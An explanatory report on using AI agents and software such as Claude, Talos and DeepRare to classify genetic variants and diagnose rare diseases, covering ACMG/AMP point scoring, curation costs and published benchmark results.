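Inheritance narrows the list further. If a child is ill and both parents are healthy, a disease that needs only one faulty copy of a gene often comes from a new variant, which neither parent carries. If the disease needs two faulty copies, the child usually received one from each parent. A new variant proves little by itself, because a person typically has one or two new variants that alter a protein, according to the British *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024* (Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024).

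This filter fails when a parent has a mild, unnoticed form of the disease, because the software treats the shared variant as harmless. A doctor could find the error by examining the parent. If the man tested is not the child's biological father, the software will list thousands of apparently new variants instead of a few dozen.

Software also ranks variants by their likely effect on the protein. A variant that introduces an early stop signal usually disables that copy of the gene. One that changes a single building block of the protein may have no effect, so laboratories assess it with programs such as REVEL, which combines 18 prediction tools into a score from 0 to 1. Farris notes that REVEL is less reliable for variants that make a protein overactive. Another program, SpliceAI, predicts whether a variant disrupts splicing, in which the cell cuts and rejoins the RNA copy of a gene before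 using it to make a protein. Laboratory tests on the RNA or the protein can expose a wrong prediction.

Finally, the software compares the patient's symptoms with the diseases linked to each remaining gene. Seizures alone do little to narrow the list, because hundreds of genes can cause them, but an unusual combination of features may point to a single gene. If the doctor left out an important symptom, the right gene may rank too low for anyone to examine it. The doctor may notice this if a gene they suspected is missing from the shortlist.

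### Curation and its cost in staff time

For each remaining variant, a curator then checks whether anyone has found it in other patients with the same disease, whether affected relatives carry it and healthy ones do not, and whether laboratory experiments have shown that it damages the protein. The evidence is scattered across databases and papers, some of which use outdated names for the variant.

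Published classifications of genetic variants are not reliable enough to copy. Richards and colleagues wrote that disease databases often contain wrong classifications, including some from peer-reviewed papers. Several papers may also describe the same patient, so a curator can count one case more than once. Overlapping lists of authors or hospitals are the first clue that papers share a patient.

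Andreas Laner, a geneticist in Munich, teaches curators never to adopt a classification uncritically, whether it comes from a database, a paper or AI software. *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* (Laner, 2026) says they should look for the underlying evidence and start by assuming that the variant is harmless. This would be good advice for an AI agent too, because an agent that starts by searching for proof of harm will probably find something that looks like it.

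This is the bottleneck MacArthur described to Anthropic, and he added that a single patient may have several variants to curate. His figure of one in 17 Australians with a genetic disorder matches the ratio Durkie and colleagues give for rare diseases in Britain, so it may be a general estimate rather than an Australian count. He did not say exactly how many hours a variant takes, so the following table uses invented numbers for illustration and assumes a full-time year of 1,800 hours.

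| Scenario for 1,000 families | Variants per family | Hours per variant | Total hours | Full-time years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 3 | 2 | 6,000 | 3 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 20,000 | 11 |
| Heavy | 10 | 8 | 80,000 | 44 |

In the medium scenario, if half of the families got no answer and the laboratory repeated the work for them every year, it would need another five or six full-time curators.

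The time AI can save depends on how long its work takes to check. If a curator could check an agent's summary of a variant in half an hour, the medium scenario would need 2,500 hours instead of 20,000. If the curator had to reread most of the papers and took three hours, AI would save only a quarter of the time.

### The classification rules

Curators weigh the evidence under rules that Richards and colleagues wrote for two professional bodies, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG). The rules have five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90% certain, a threshold the group called arbitrary.

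Each of the 28 criteria counts for or against disease with a certain strength. Evidence for disease can be supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. In the original version, curators compare the evidence with a list of combinations. For example, one very strong and one moderate criterion make a variant likely pathogenic, according to a guide from Mass General, a hospital in Boston.

Most of the laboratory specialists the group consulted in 2013 preferred a points system. The group rejected it because scientists did not understand the evidence precisely enough to justify exact numbers.

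A working group at ClinGen, an American project that refines the rules for interpreting genetic variants, estimated how much each strength of evidence raises the odds that a variant causes disease. *Recommendations for interpreting the loss of function PVS1 ACMG/AMP variant criterion* (Abou Tayoun, Pesaran and colleagues, 2018) gives the odds as 2.08 to 1 for supporting evidence, 4.33 to 1 for moderate, 18.7 to 1 for strong and 350 to 1 for very strong.

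Each of these figures is about the square of the previous one, so the strengths can be scored as 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020) introduced this scoring system. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08, so adding points is equivalent to multiplying odds. Evidence against disease gets negative points.

| Total points | Class |
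|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain significance |
| −1 to −5 | Likely benign |
| −6 or less | Benign |

ClinGen's group derived the odds by fitting a mathematical model to the existing rules, so the objection from 2013 still partly applies. In *Assessing Allele Frequency Information*, a study of expert panel guidelines, switching to a points system changed the classification of 299 of 6,606 variants (4.5%). Of the 1,773 variants that had been classified as pathogenic, 43 became uncertain.

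### An invented case

Suppose a three-year-old has delayed development and an unusual combination of features that doctors associate with a single gene. One faulty copy of that gene is enough to cause the disease. The laboratory finds an early stop signal in one of the child's two copies, and no one in gnomAD has the same variant. The laboratory then tests the parents, confirms that they are the biological parents, and finds that neither carries the variant.

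| Evidence | Points | Total | Probability in the model | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The variant disables the gene | 8 | 8 | 97.5% | Uncertain until there is other evidence |
| It is absent from population databases | 1 | 9 | 98.8% | Likely pathogenic |
| It is new in the child | 4 | 13 | 99.9% | Pathogenic |

The model starts from a 10% chance that the variant causes disease, or odds of 1 to 9. Eight points multiply the odds by 350, giving about 39 to 1, or a 97.5% chance. That is well above 90%, but Durkie and colleagues require at least two criteria, so a British laboratory would still call the variant uncertain at this stage.

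Laboratories disagree about how to score the second row. Absence from population databases originally counted as moderate evidence, worth two points. In 2020 ClinGen recommended reducing this to one point because everyone has several rare variants, most of them harmless. Britain has kept two points for now, so a laboratory there would reach a total of 10 and call the variant pathogenic before testing the parents.

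With only one point for absence, the variant would not match any of the original combinations for likely pathogenic. It could be classified that way only under the points version, which ClinGen's expert panel for the cancer gene PALB2 follows in accepting a gene-disabling variant with one supporting criterion as likely pathogenic.

The first eight points are the easiest to award wrongly. Cells usually destroy RNA copies that contain an early stop signal, so they make little or no protein from them. But if the stop signal is near the end of the gene, the RNA often survives and the protein is only slightly shorter. Abou Tayoun and colleagues recommend two points instead of eight if the variant removes less than 10% of the protein and the missing part has no known importance. The child's variant would then have three points after the database search, making it uncertain, and seven after the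 parents' tests, making it only likely pathogenic.

A known variant in the breast cancer gene BRCA2 introduces a stop signal that removes the last 93 building blocks of the protein, yet it does not cause a high or moderate risk of familial breast cancer. A laboratory could include this variant in a test set to check whether a curator or program accounts for the position of the stop signal.

The four points for a new variant also require that the child's symptoms fit the gene, and the evidence is weaker if the symptoms are as general as intellectual disability. This criterion already includes the fit with the symptoms, so a curator who awarded separate points for it would count the same evidence twice.

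For many variants, no single piece of evidence is as strong as a disabled gene. *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* includes a variant that changes one building block of a protein and scores exactly six points. It gets two points because it was found in patients who also have a harmful variant in their other copy of the gene, and two because a different change at the same position causes disease. Computer predictions and rarity add one point each. If a curator or an agent misread one paper, the variant could easily drop from likely pathogenic to uncertain.

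Arithmetic mistakes also occur. In one of Laner's examples, someone had called a variant likely pathogenic although its evidence added up to only two points. Anyone can find such an error by redoing the sum. Double counting is harder to spot because the sum is correct and the reader has to know that two criteria rest on the same observation.

### The new version of the rules

The 2015 rules, with later refinements, are still in force. Their replacement, version 4, has been expected for years. British guideline writers expected it in 2024, and according to Farris's slides, the points system would become official by 2026. The third round of testing began on 14 July 2026, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News*. ClinGen still states on the online calculator for the tests that the new rules are a draft and that the tool is not for clinical use.

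Version 4 will make points the standard and add decision trees to guide curators through the evidence. The draft keeps the thresholds for pathogenic and likely pathogenic but makes it easier to call a variant benign, at −4 points instead of −6. Some criteria will also change weight, so the invented case could get a different total.

*Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, reports an earlier test of the draft. Specialist laboratories classified 30 variants, with about 26 classifications of each. For 28 of the variants, more than 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was harmful, uncertain or harmless. The hardest was a deletion that removed part of a protein, with 16 classifications of likely pathogenic and 10 of uncertain.

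All the laboratories in that test received the same supporting evidence. In ordinary work they also have to find the evidence, so they probably agree less often. MacArthur wants to give that search to agents.

### The report and reanalysis

Classifying a variant as pathogenic means that it can cause a particular disease, but someone still has to decide whether the patient has that disease. A child with epilepsy might carry a pathogenic variant in a heart gene that has nothing to do with the seizures. Durkie and colleagues therefore recommend that the referring doctor, the laboratory scientist and other specialists discuss the result, often by email. They may discover a mistake when treatment fails, or when a relative has the disease but not the variant.

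Uncertain variants cause the most trouble in reports. About a third of reports from multi-gene tests include at least one, according to Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026), in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*. They recommend reporting such a variant when a patient's symptoms fit the gene, because the family can then take further tests, but doctors should not base treatment on it. Of the uncertain variants that laboratories later reclassify, 75% to 95% move towards benign, so following one up is more likely to rule it out as the cause than to confirm it.

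If the laboratory finds no genetic cause, it can keep the DNA data and analyse it again later without a new blood sample. MacArthur said families may wait many years for this reanalysis, although researchers publish new disease genes every week. He wants to give families answers, ideally within hours.

One patient, Abbey, spent 15 years without a diagnosis until the Centre for Population Genomics (CPG) matched her genomic data with data from other undiagnosed families around the world, according to CPG's *News & Events*. In June 2026, CPG announced an open-source tool that automatically re-examines stored DNA data.

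A reanalysis system can miss a newly published gene, which leaves the family waiting, or send too many alerts, which uses up curators' time. A long gap between a gene's publication and the alert is a sign of the first problem, and a high share of rejected alerts is a sign of the second. Laboratories can test for both by running the system on old data from patients who have since been diagnosed.

### Agents at the Centre for Population Genomics

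In the system MacArthur's team is building with Murdoch Children's and the Victorian Clinical Genetics Service, separate agents might check population databases, search clinical registries, and monitor the published literature. Human curators decide what the findings mean.

In the invented case, the population agent would report that the variant is absent from gnomAD and, if it is well designed, that the database has good data for that part of the gene. The registry agent would look for other patients with variants in the same gene, and the literature agent would collect papers about them. Claude would then combine the findings into a summary or draft classification with links to the evidence. MacArthur said the tools should make it easy for experts to check results against the evidence, but his team does not appear to have published the design in detail.

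Because the work is divided, each agent needs instructions for only one type of source, and the team can test each agent separately. If the literature agent misses papers, for example, the team can give it variants with a known set of publications and count how many of those papers it finds.

Dividing the work between agents also creates a new risk of counting evidence twice. A hospital might enter a patient in a clinical registry and describe the same patient in a journal. The registry agent and the literature agent would each report a case, and the combined summary would list one patient as two. A curator might notice that the age, sex and symptoms are identical. The team could also have another agent compare the cases before anyone adds up the points.

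Language models sometimes invent a reference or misstate what a real paper contains. An invented reference is easy to detect because its link doesn't work. A wrong summary of a real paper is more dangerous. For example, the paper may describe a different variant in the same gene, which the curator will discover only by opening it. A direct link to the relevant passage would therefore be much more useful than a general citation.

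Earlier classifications pose a similar problem. ClinGen has dropped the criterion that gave a point when a "reputable source" called a variant pathogenic, so an agent that finds a variant labelled "pathogenic" in a database must look for the reasons behind the label and give no points for the label itself.

Curators could also come to trust the system too much. If 50 drafts in a row are correct, a busy curator may approve the next one without reading it closely. The team could measure this by putting deliberate mistakes into some drafts and counting how many the curators catch.

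The Centre was working on AI diagnosis before it used Claude. In June 2024 the Australian government granted it nearly AUD 8 million to study safer use of advanced analytics, including AI. That is more than twice the value of Anthropic's credits for all four institutions, so it may be hard to tell how much of any later improvement is due to Claude.

### Diagnostic software at ANU

Andrews's team is putting specialists' knowledge into software to build what ANU (2026) described as "reliable, reproducible systems". The team also hopes to find links between genes and diseases that nobody has noticed.

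A specialist might explain, for example, that a stop signal matters less near the end of a gene. Claude Code can turn this into a program that finds the position of the stop signal, calculates how much of the protein is missing and awards the right number of points. The team can then test the program on variants with known answers and ask Claude Code to correct any mistakes. Once finished, the program runs without Claude.

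Commercial programs such as VarSome and Franklin already suggest classifications, so Andrews went too far when he said of the specialists' knowledge, "Until now, that knowledge couldn't be automated." Claude Code may still make it much cheaper to write software for one disease or one team, including rules that no company would find profitable to program. Andrews gave no figures for how quickly his team builds its tools or how accurate they are.

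The typical error in this design is a rule that the specialist explained badly or Claude Code programmed wrongly. If the program measured the distance from the wrong end of the gene, it would misjudge every variant of that type in the same way. Such an error is serious but easy to spot with a good test set. It is harder to notice that a rule is missing because the specialist thought it too obvious to mention.

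ANU's project may involve more than writing programs, since Anthropic says the team is also using Claude to analyse sequencing data. Neither organisation has explained how the team divides the work between Claude and the finished software.

### Comparing the two designs

Using Claude to read evidence costs money for every patient, while a fixed program costs money mainly when someone writes or changes it. At the AUD 40 per patient in the earlier pricing example, analysing 1,000 families once would cost AUD 40,000. Repeating the full analysis every month would cost AUD 480,000 a year, almost as much as ANU's whole award. Using Claude Code for 1,000 hours of light programming would cost about AUD 1,000 at Anthropic's example rate. Ordinary computers could then run the program cheaply every night, although the staff who test and maintain it would cost far more than the credits.

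A fixed program is also more repeatable, because it should give the same answer whenever it uses the same patient data and database versions. A language model may summarise the same paper differently each time, and Anthropic may replace the model with a newer one. MacArthur's team can reduce the problem by running difficult cases several times and flagging any disagreement, but each extra run uses credits.

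A program is easier to check in some respects, because a specialist can review a rule once and the laboratory can test it on hundreds of variants before using it. Abou Tayoun and colleagues, for example, had expert groups apply their advice on gene-disabling variants to 56 real ones. The groups agreed with the recommended strength for 89% of the variants, and the differences came from special rules for particular diseases. The same variants could serve as a first test of a program for this criterion.

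When a laboratory uses agents, a curator has to check the evidence in each new case. But an agent can explain its conclusion in plain language and link to the source, which may help a doctor who cannot read code. The laboratory should save these explanations and the data behind them, since British guidelines already require an audit trail of the sources used.

The fixed program's main weakness is that it can handle only what its programmers anticipated. Durkie and colleagues write that their guidelines cannot cover every scenario and that scientists must use professional judgement. A case report from 2009 may describe a child's symptoms in words that match no standard term, and Claude is much better suited than a fixed program to reading such a report.

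The two designs would therefore work well together. Ordinary software could filter the variants, check the databases for changes and add up the points, without sending patient data to an outside company. Claude would read only the papers and case descriptions that require interpretation, and a curator would check its reading before the software used it. For 1,000 undiagnosed families, this would avoid paying for Claude to reread unchanged evidence every month.

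## How well AI performs at genetic diagnosis

Neither the Centre for Population Genomics nor ANU appears to have published any results from its diagnosis work with Claude. The Centre's news items up to 9 September 2026 cover Anthropic's award but no findings from it, and Anthropic wrote in July that the Centre was still building its system.

The closest evidence comes from Talos, a reanalysis tool that the Centre and its partners developed before the Anthropic award, and from studies of other AI systems. Talos uses fixed rules instead of a language model and has led to a diagnosis for about 5% of patients whose earlier tests found nothing. Language models do well on cases where the diagnosis is already known and have found diagnoses that specialists missed, but nobody appears to have compared one with Talos on the same patients.

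### How researchers test diagnostic AI

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Solved cases | Whether a system finds the known answer | How it would do with harder patients |
| Stored data from unsolved cases | How many new diagnoses it adds | How many diagnoses it missed |
| New results in a working clinic | Its effect on waiting times, staff and families | Whether another tool would do as well, unless there is a comparison group |

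Solved cases are the easiest to obtain because many come from published reports. However, a language model may have seen the same reports in training and may give the right answer from memory. Researchers can reduce this risk by using private hospital records. Even then, the test includes only solved cases, so it leaves out the undiagnosed patients who most need help.

### Talos, the baseline

Talos is the open-source tool the Centre announced in June 2026. It checks a patient's stored variants against ClinVar, a public database of variant classifications, and PanelApp Australia, which lists genes linked to disease and how each disease is inherited. It then applies rules based on the ACMG/AMP criteria, according to the Centre for Population Genomics' documentation, *Talos*. On later runs it reports only variants for which the evidence has changed.

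According to Microsoft's *Talos*, an account by two of the organisations involved, the developers first ran the Talos tool on 1,089 patients whose DNA had already been analysed by hand by experts. Among critically ill Australian children whose parents' DNA was also available, Talos found 90% of the diagnoses within its scope and flagged 1.3 variants per family for experts to review. Among American families whose earlier tests had been uninformative, it found 47 of 54 diagnoses (87%), again flagging 1.3 variants per family.

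Most of the missed diagnoses resulted from Talos being conservative. Some patients had a disease caused by two faulty copies of a gene, and ClinVar had no supporting evidence for their variants. Human analysts had diagnosed them using other evidence, such as laboratory experiments. Researchers usually publish such experiments, so an agent that reads the literature might recover some of these diagnoses. This is probably the clearest opportunity for Claude to improve on Talos.

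The developers then ran Talos on data from 4,735 people who remained undiagnosed after earlier testing. It led to 241 new diagnoses in 238 people, an added yield of 5.1%, and accredited laboratories confirmed every variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Of the new diagnoses, 32% came from newly discovered links between genes and diseases, 22% from reclassified variants, and 45% from better filtering and analysis, which included types of variant the original laboratory had not examined.

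Nobody knows how many diagnoses Talos missed in this group. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*, a study of Australian practice, cites a combined analysis of 29 studies in which 10% of patients received a diagnosis when their data were reanalysed after about two years. Talos's figure may be lower because it misses cases human analysts would find, or because its patients had better initial tests.

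Talos is also fast and cheap. Over 29 monthly runs, patients were diagnosed an average of 32 days after new evidence appeared in a public database. The first run on each group produced 92% of the diagnoses, and in later months experts had to review only about one new variant per 200 patients. Preparing 1,000 genomes cost about USD 11, and AZoLifeSciences' *Open-Source Genomic Tool Accelerates Diagnoses for Rare Diseases* (2026) put the monthly reruns at less than USD 2 a year. In the earlier pricing example, a full monthly analysis of 1,000 families with Claude cost AUD 480,000 a year. It would therefore make sense to run Talos on everyone and use Claude only where its reading ability might change the result.

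Exomiser, a widely used program that gives experts a long ranked list of variants, is another baseline besides Talos. Talos found about as many diagnoses as Exomiser when experts reviewed Exomiser's whole list, but more when they reviewed only the top five variants or the top one. The two tools also found different variants, so a laboratory would do best to use both.

### The burden of false leads

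Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 undiagnosed patients, 250 of whom could be diagnosed. A tool that finds 90% of these diagnoses would solve 225 cases. If it flags 1.3 variants per patient, experts would have to review 6,500 variants, or about 29 for each diagnosis.

The table compares this tool with two invented alternatives. The second tool finds 98% of the diagnoses but flags 11 variants per patient. *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients* (2020) reported the same number as its median shortlist, a large improvement on the 121 variants in that laboratory's manual process. In the last row, Claude checks the first tool's 6,500 variants and discards 80% of the false leads, but also 5% of the correct ones.

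| Tool | Diagnoses | Variants to review | Variants per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 225 | 6,500 | 29 |
| Long list | 245 | 55,000 | 224 |
| Short list checked by Claude | 214 | 1,469 | 7 |

The long list yields 20 more diagnoses than the short one but requires 48,500 more reviews, or about 2,400 for each extra diagnosis. A small gain in sensitivity can therefore take a great deal of staff time.

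Claude's check would save about 5,000 four-hour reviews, or roughly 11 years of full-time work. It would cost about AUD 13,000 in credits at the price per variant in the earlier example. But 11 families would lose a diagnosis. The check would be worthwhile only if the curators used the time saved to solve more than 11 other cases, or if they sampled the discarded variants and caught most of the mistakes.

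The real workload may be higher than in the first row. Talos flagged 1.3 variants when both parents' DNA was available, but most of the 4,735 undiagnosed patients were tested alone. Without the parents' DNA, more variants stay on the list.

### Extracting evidence from papers

MacArthur has already helped test language models on literature searches, one of the jobs he wants to give to agents. He co-authored *Evidence Aggregator* (Twede, Conard and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool based on GPT-4-generation models. Given a gene, the tool collects papers about it, finds the variants and patients in each paper, and records details such as symptoms and inheritance. The team compared the tool's output with evidence specialists had collected by hand.

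| Task | Share of correct items found | Share of output that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Select relevant papers | 97% | 83% |
| Find the variants in a paper | 95% | 82% |
| Match each variant to the right patient | 78% | 77% |

The last row matters most to a curator, who must know how many separate patients have a variant and whether their symptoms match. A tool that finds the variant but assigns it to the wrong patient can make weak evidence look strong.

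The 97% also applies only to papers that the tool was allowed to process. The specialists found 392 relevant papers, but only 133 were open access with a suitable licence. The Centre's literature agent will need access to journals, because a better model would not solve this problem.

Reviewers looked at 470 points on which the tool and the specialists disagreed, without knowing the source of either answer, and sided with the tool in half of them. The results in the table use the corrected answers. A project that scored Claude against one curator's unchecked notes could easily count some of its correct answers as mistakes.

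Twede and colleagues also timed eight analysts, two of whom were co-authors of the study. With the tool, the analysts took 17.9 minutes per case instead of 27.2 and read more than twice as many papers. But the session with the tool always came second, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The cases were unsolved, so the timings do not show whether the analysts reached better conclusions. Saving nine minutes in a first review is also weak evidence that the tool would shorten the many hours that MacArthur said experts can spend on one variant.

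*VarLitBench and VarLitAgent for Benchmarking and Automating LLM-Assisted Functional Evidence Curation* compared Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two OpenAI models on papers about laboratory experiments. When screening abstracts, all four found between 87% and 90% of the relevant papers, and Sonnet had the best balance between missed papers and false alarms. OpenAI's o4-mini was best at deciding whether an experiment was evidence for or against a genetic variant causing disease. Another AI model judged the Claude models' summaries closest to those of expert curators.

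Grading the strength of the evidence remained difficult for all four models. This is a serious weakness because a wrong grade can change how a variant is classified. If a variant already has three points, grading moderate evidence as strong brings the total to seven instead of five, which changes the classification from uncertain to likely pathogenic. A curator should therefore check the grade even when the model's summary is accurate.

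*Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026) reports that o4-mini's specificity, a measure of how well it avoids false alarms, was 99.4%, against 82.8% for the other model. This was partly because o4-mini answered "not clear" more often when evidence was mixed or weak. Such caution suits a system that drafts work for experts, provided that the experts follow up the unclear cases.

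*OtoVCE*, a study of variants that cause hearing loss, tested a system in which a language model read the papers and an ordinary program applied fixed classification rules. Adding the model raised sensitivity, the share of harmful variants the system recognised, by 5.5 percentage points. The gain is modest, but it supports limiting Claude to evidence that fixed rules cannot handle.

### Ranking diseases in solved cases

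DeepRare, a system of agents built around the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, resembles MacArthur's design. Separate agents analyse the patient's symptoms, examine the DNA data and search for literature and similar cases. The central model combines their findings into a ranked list of diseases, then searches for further evidence for and against each one.

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested its AI system on patients from two Chinese hospitals whose diagnoses had been confirmed by genetic tests. The figures show how often each system ranked the correct disease first.

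| Hospital | Patients | DeepRare, symptoms only | DeepRare, symptoms and DNA | Exomiser, symptoms and DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | 168 | 39.9% | 69.1% | 55.9% |
| Hunan | 162 | 33.3% | 63.6% | 58.0% |

DeepRare solved about 22 more cases than Exomiser at the first hospital but only about nine more at the second. DeepRare uses Exomiser as one of its tools, so the comparison measures what the agents add to existing software. Because the hospital data were private, the model is unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

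In a separate test on 163 cases, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64.4%, compared with an average of 54.6% for five doctors with at least ten years' experience. Both worked from a list of symptoms, and the doctors could use search engines but not AI. Doctors in a clinic can also examine patients and order tests, so the result does not mean that DeepRare would do better there.

Specialists examined 200 cases in which the correct disease was not among DeepRare's top five diagnoses. In 41% of them, the system had given too much weight to a general symptom or too little to a distinctive one. In 38.5%, it had chosen a disease that closely resembles the right one. Factual errors in its reasoning accounted for only 2.5%. The reviewers judged 95.4% of DeepRare's references accurate and relevant, but some of the others linked to web pages that do not exist.

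A curator who only checks whether each cited fact is true would miss most of these mistakes. The system could help by also showing the second-best explanation and the symptoms that neither explanation accounts for.

A more recent system called liteOdyssey gives a general language model a written procedure for gathering and weighing evidence. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues developed the procedure from 50 solved cases (*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, 2026). An AI model proposed changes after each round of mistakes, and clinicians decided which to accept.

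The team gave liteOdyssey only symptoms, without DNA data. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it ranked the right disease first in 59.3% of 1,243 published cases, compared with 26.5% for GPT-5.4 alone. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with the same procedure, scoring 57.6% on one set of 370 cases where GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%.

The procedure itself improved accuracy considerably. Under stricter scoring on those 370 cases, GPT-5.4 alone got 34.3% right, compared with 44.9% with a better prompt and access to medical databases, and 55.9% with the full procedure. This is encouraging for Andrews's plan at ANU to encode specialists' knowledge, although his team is writing software, while liteOdyssey's procedure is plain text that a model follows.

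The results were much worse for 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people still undiagnosed after ordinary medical investigation. Using the slightly older GPT-5.3, liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first in 20.4% of these cases, compared with 16.7% for the model alone. Specialists had eventually solved every case, so the answers were known, but the patients' symptoms were often unusual. The fall from 59.3% to 20.4% is a good reason not to estimate Claude's value to undiagnosed Australian families from its scores on published cases. However, MacArthur's agents will have DNA data, which raised DeepRare's scores by about 30 percentage points.

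### Reanalysing unsolved cases with a language model

The study closest to MacArthur's aim comes from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), the researchers gave the company's o3 Deep Research model the symptoms and a filtered list of variants for each of 376 unsolved cases. The model proposed a genetic cause and explained its evidence. At least two members of the team reviewed each proposal, and a finding counted as a diagnosis only after an accredited laboratory confirmed it.

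The work led to 18 diagnoses, a yield of 4.8%. Seven were rediscoveries, which had already been made elsewhere but were missing from the record the team used. The other 11 give a yield of 2.9%. The rate also varied by group, at 1% for 200 children who had died suddenly and without explanation, 10% for 100 people with neurodevelopmental conditions, and 13% for young people with early psychosis, a group of only 15.

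The same workflow had done much better on solved cases, where it found the correct gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 patients. Many of the unsolved cases probably could not be diagnosed from the available data.

Talos and o3 analysed different patients, so their yields of 5.1% and 4.8% don't show that they are equally good. Several of the variants in the Boston study were already listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic in public databases, so a program like Talos might have found them for about one US cent per patient. In another case, o3 linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and correctly suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing. The deletion was not on the list of variants, so a program that only filters the list would have missed it.

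The researchers did not measure cost, staff time or the number of false leads. If the model proposed one explanation for each of the 376 cases, experts reviewed about 21 explanations per diagnosis. Some cases may have had more than one explanation and others none.

### Software and agents for sequencing data

The diagnostic software from Andrews's team at ANU should be compared with existing free programs for classifying variants, using variants that the team did not use during development. *Automating ACMG variant classifications with BIAS-2015 v2.1.1* (Eisenhart, Brickey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program, which applies 19 of the 28 ACMG/AMP criteria and performs better than InterVar, an older program.

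AI agents are less reliable when they analyse the data themselves. LatchBio's *VariantBench* tests them on 118 tasks that involve finding and interpreting genetic variants. Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place, each passing 42.1% of attempts. Agents often completed the standard steps but failed when they had to inspect unusual data or combine several kinds of biological evidence. They had particular trouble with repetitive DNA and large rearrangements, which ordinary software also handles poorly.

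The tasks cover much more than rare disease, so 42.1% is not an estimate of diagnostic accuracy. The newer Opus 5.5 may do better. But the result suggests that ANU should use Claude to help build and test an analysis program, and not let it analyse a patient's raw data without close supervision.

### Use in clinics

Talos is already used in routine care. The Victorian Clinical Genetics Service (VCGS), which is working with MacArthur on the Claude system, was the first Australian laboratory to adopt it. According to VCGS's *Automated reanalysis using Talos*, each month the service reanalyses data from all eligible undiagnosed patients since 2019, free of charge. Staff contact the referring doctor about a new finding before they amend the report. If the patient's symptoms have changed, the doctor must request a manual reanalysis and pay a fee.

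A language model could help with that last group by reading updated clinical notes and identifying which patients need another look. At the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, an algorithm called ThinkRare already searches for patients whom doctors should refer for genetic testing. JMIR reported that it had led to 21 new diagnoses, with a success rate of 70% among the patients tested. ThinkRare does not interpret variants, so its success rate is not comparable to the yields above.

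Clinical use also raises questions that tests on stored data cannot answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics* lists several, including who is responsible for reinterpreting old results and how families should be contacted and asked for consent. A correct diagnosis can also affect relatives. After Talos's new diagnoses, more than 50 family members had further tests, which informed decisions about treatment, monitoring and having children.

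### How to judge the projects

The Centre could learn most by running Talos and the Claude system on the same undiagnosed patients. Talos's results provide a starting point for each measure.

| Measure | What to count | Talos's result |
|---|---|---|
| Added yield | Confirmed diagnoses that existing methods did not find | 5.1% of undiagnosed patients |
| Expert hours per diagnosis | All review time, including false leads | Hours not reported; about 29 variants in the worked example |
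| Missed diagnoses | Known diagnoses that the system fails to flag | 10% to 13% of those within its scope |
| Wrong diagnoses | Reported diagnoses that laboratories reject or later withdraw | Laboratories confirmed all the variants behind its 241 diagnoses |
| Time to an answer | Days from new evidence to diagnosis | 32 on average |

To measure added yield, the Centre should count only the diagnoses that Claude finds and Talos misses, and report rediscoveries separately. It will also need a large group of patients. If Claude added one percentage point in a trial of 1,000 patients, that would be only 10 extra diagnoses, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 points.

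Expert hours should include time spent checking Claude's summaries. Half of the analysts should start with the tool and half without it, so that practice does not distort the comparison. To measure missed diagnoses fairly, the team could use patients diagnosed after the model's training ended. ANU can use the same measures for its finished software, and should also record the staff time needed to build and maintain it.

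Time to an answer should be measured from when a discovery is published. Talos's 32 days are counted only from when the evidence enters a public database, which may be months later. A literature agent could shorten that delay by reading the paper as soon as it appears.

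## Tracing genes to cell types and choosing drug targets

Joseph Powell's project at Garvan and UNSW and the stem cell programme at Murdoch Children's Research Institute (MCRI) focus on treatment rather than diagnosis. Powell's group studies common diseases, in which many genetic variants each add a little risk, and tries to find the genes and cells through which those variants act. MCRI's researchers grow heart tissue from stem cells and test treatments on it. Claude can help both teams write analysis software and narrow down drug targets, but they still need experiments to show that acting on a target helps.

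In October 2026, Powell's group and its partners published three papers in Nature from TenK10K, the study behind his project. They had released earlier versions of at least two in 2025, before Anthropic's award, so the credits cannot explain those findings. Neither Garvan nor MCRI appears to have published a drug target it found with Claude.

### Why common diseases are hard to trace

To find the variants involved in a common disease, researchers run a genome-wide association study (GWAS). They compare the DNA of many thousands of people with and without the disease, testing millions of variants to find those that are more frequent in patients.

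*Cell-type-resolved genetic variation shapes inflammatory bowel disease risk* (2026) reports that most of the variants found this way lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. One reason, Mackenzie explains in *Gene Maps Link Hidden Genome Regions to Disease Risk*, is that those parts make up only about 2% of the genome. Another is that natural selection keeps variants that break a protein rare, since they may cause severe disease in childhood and fewer people live to pass them on. Variants that make a gene slightly more or less active do less harm, so they can become common.

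The position of such a variant does not show which gene it affects. DNA folds up inside the cell, so a control region can act on a gene hundreds of thousands of letters away. People also inherit neighbouring variants in blocks. A GWAS therefore usually points to a whole block, where perhaps only one variant matters.

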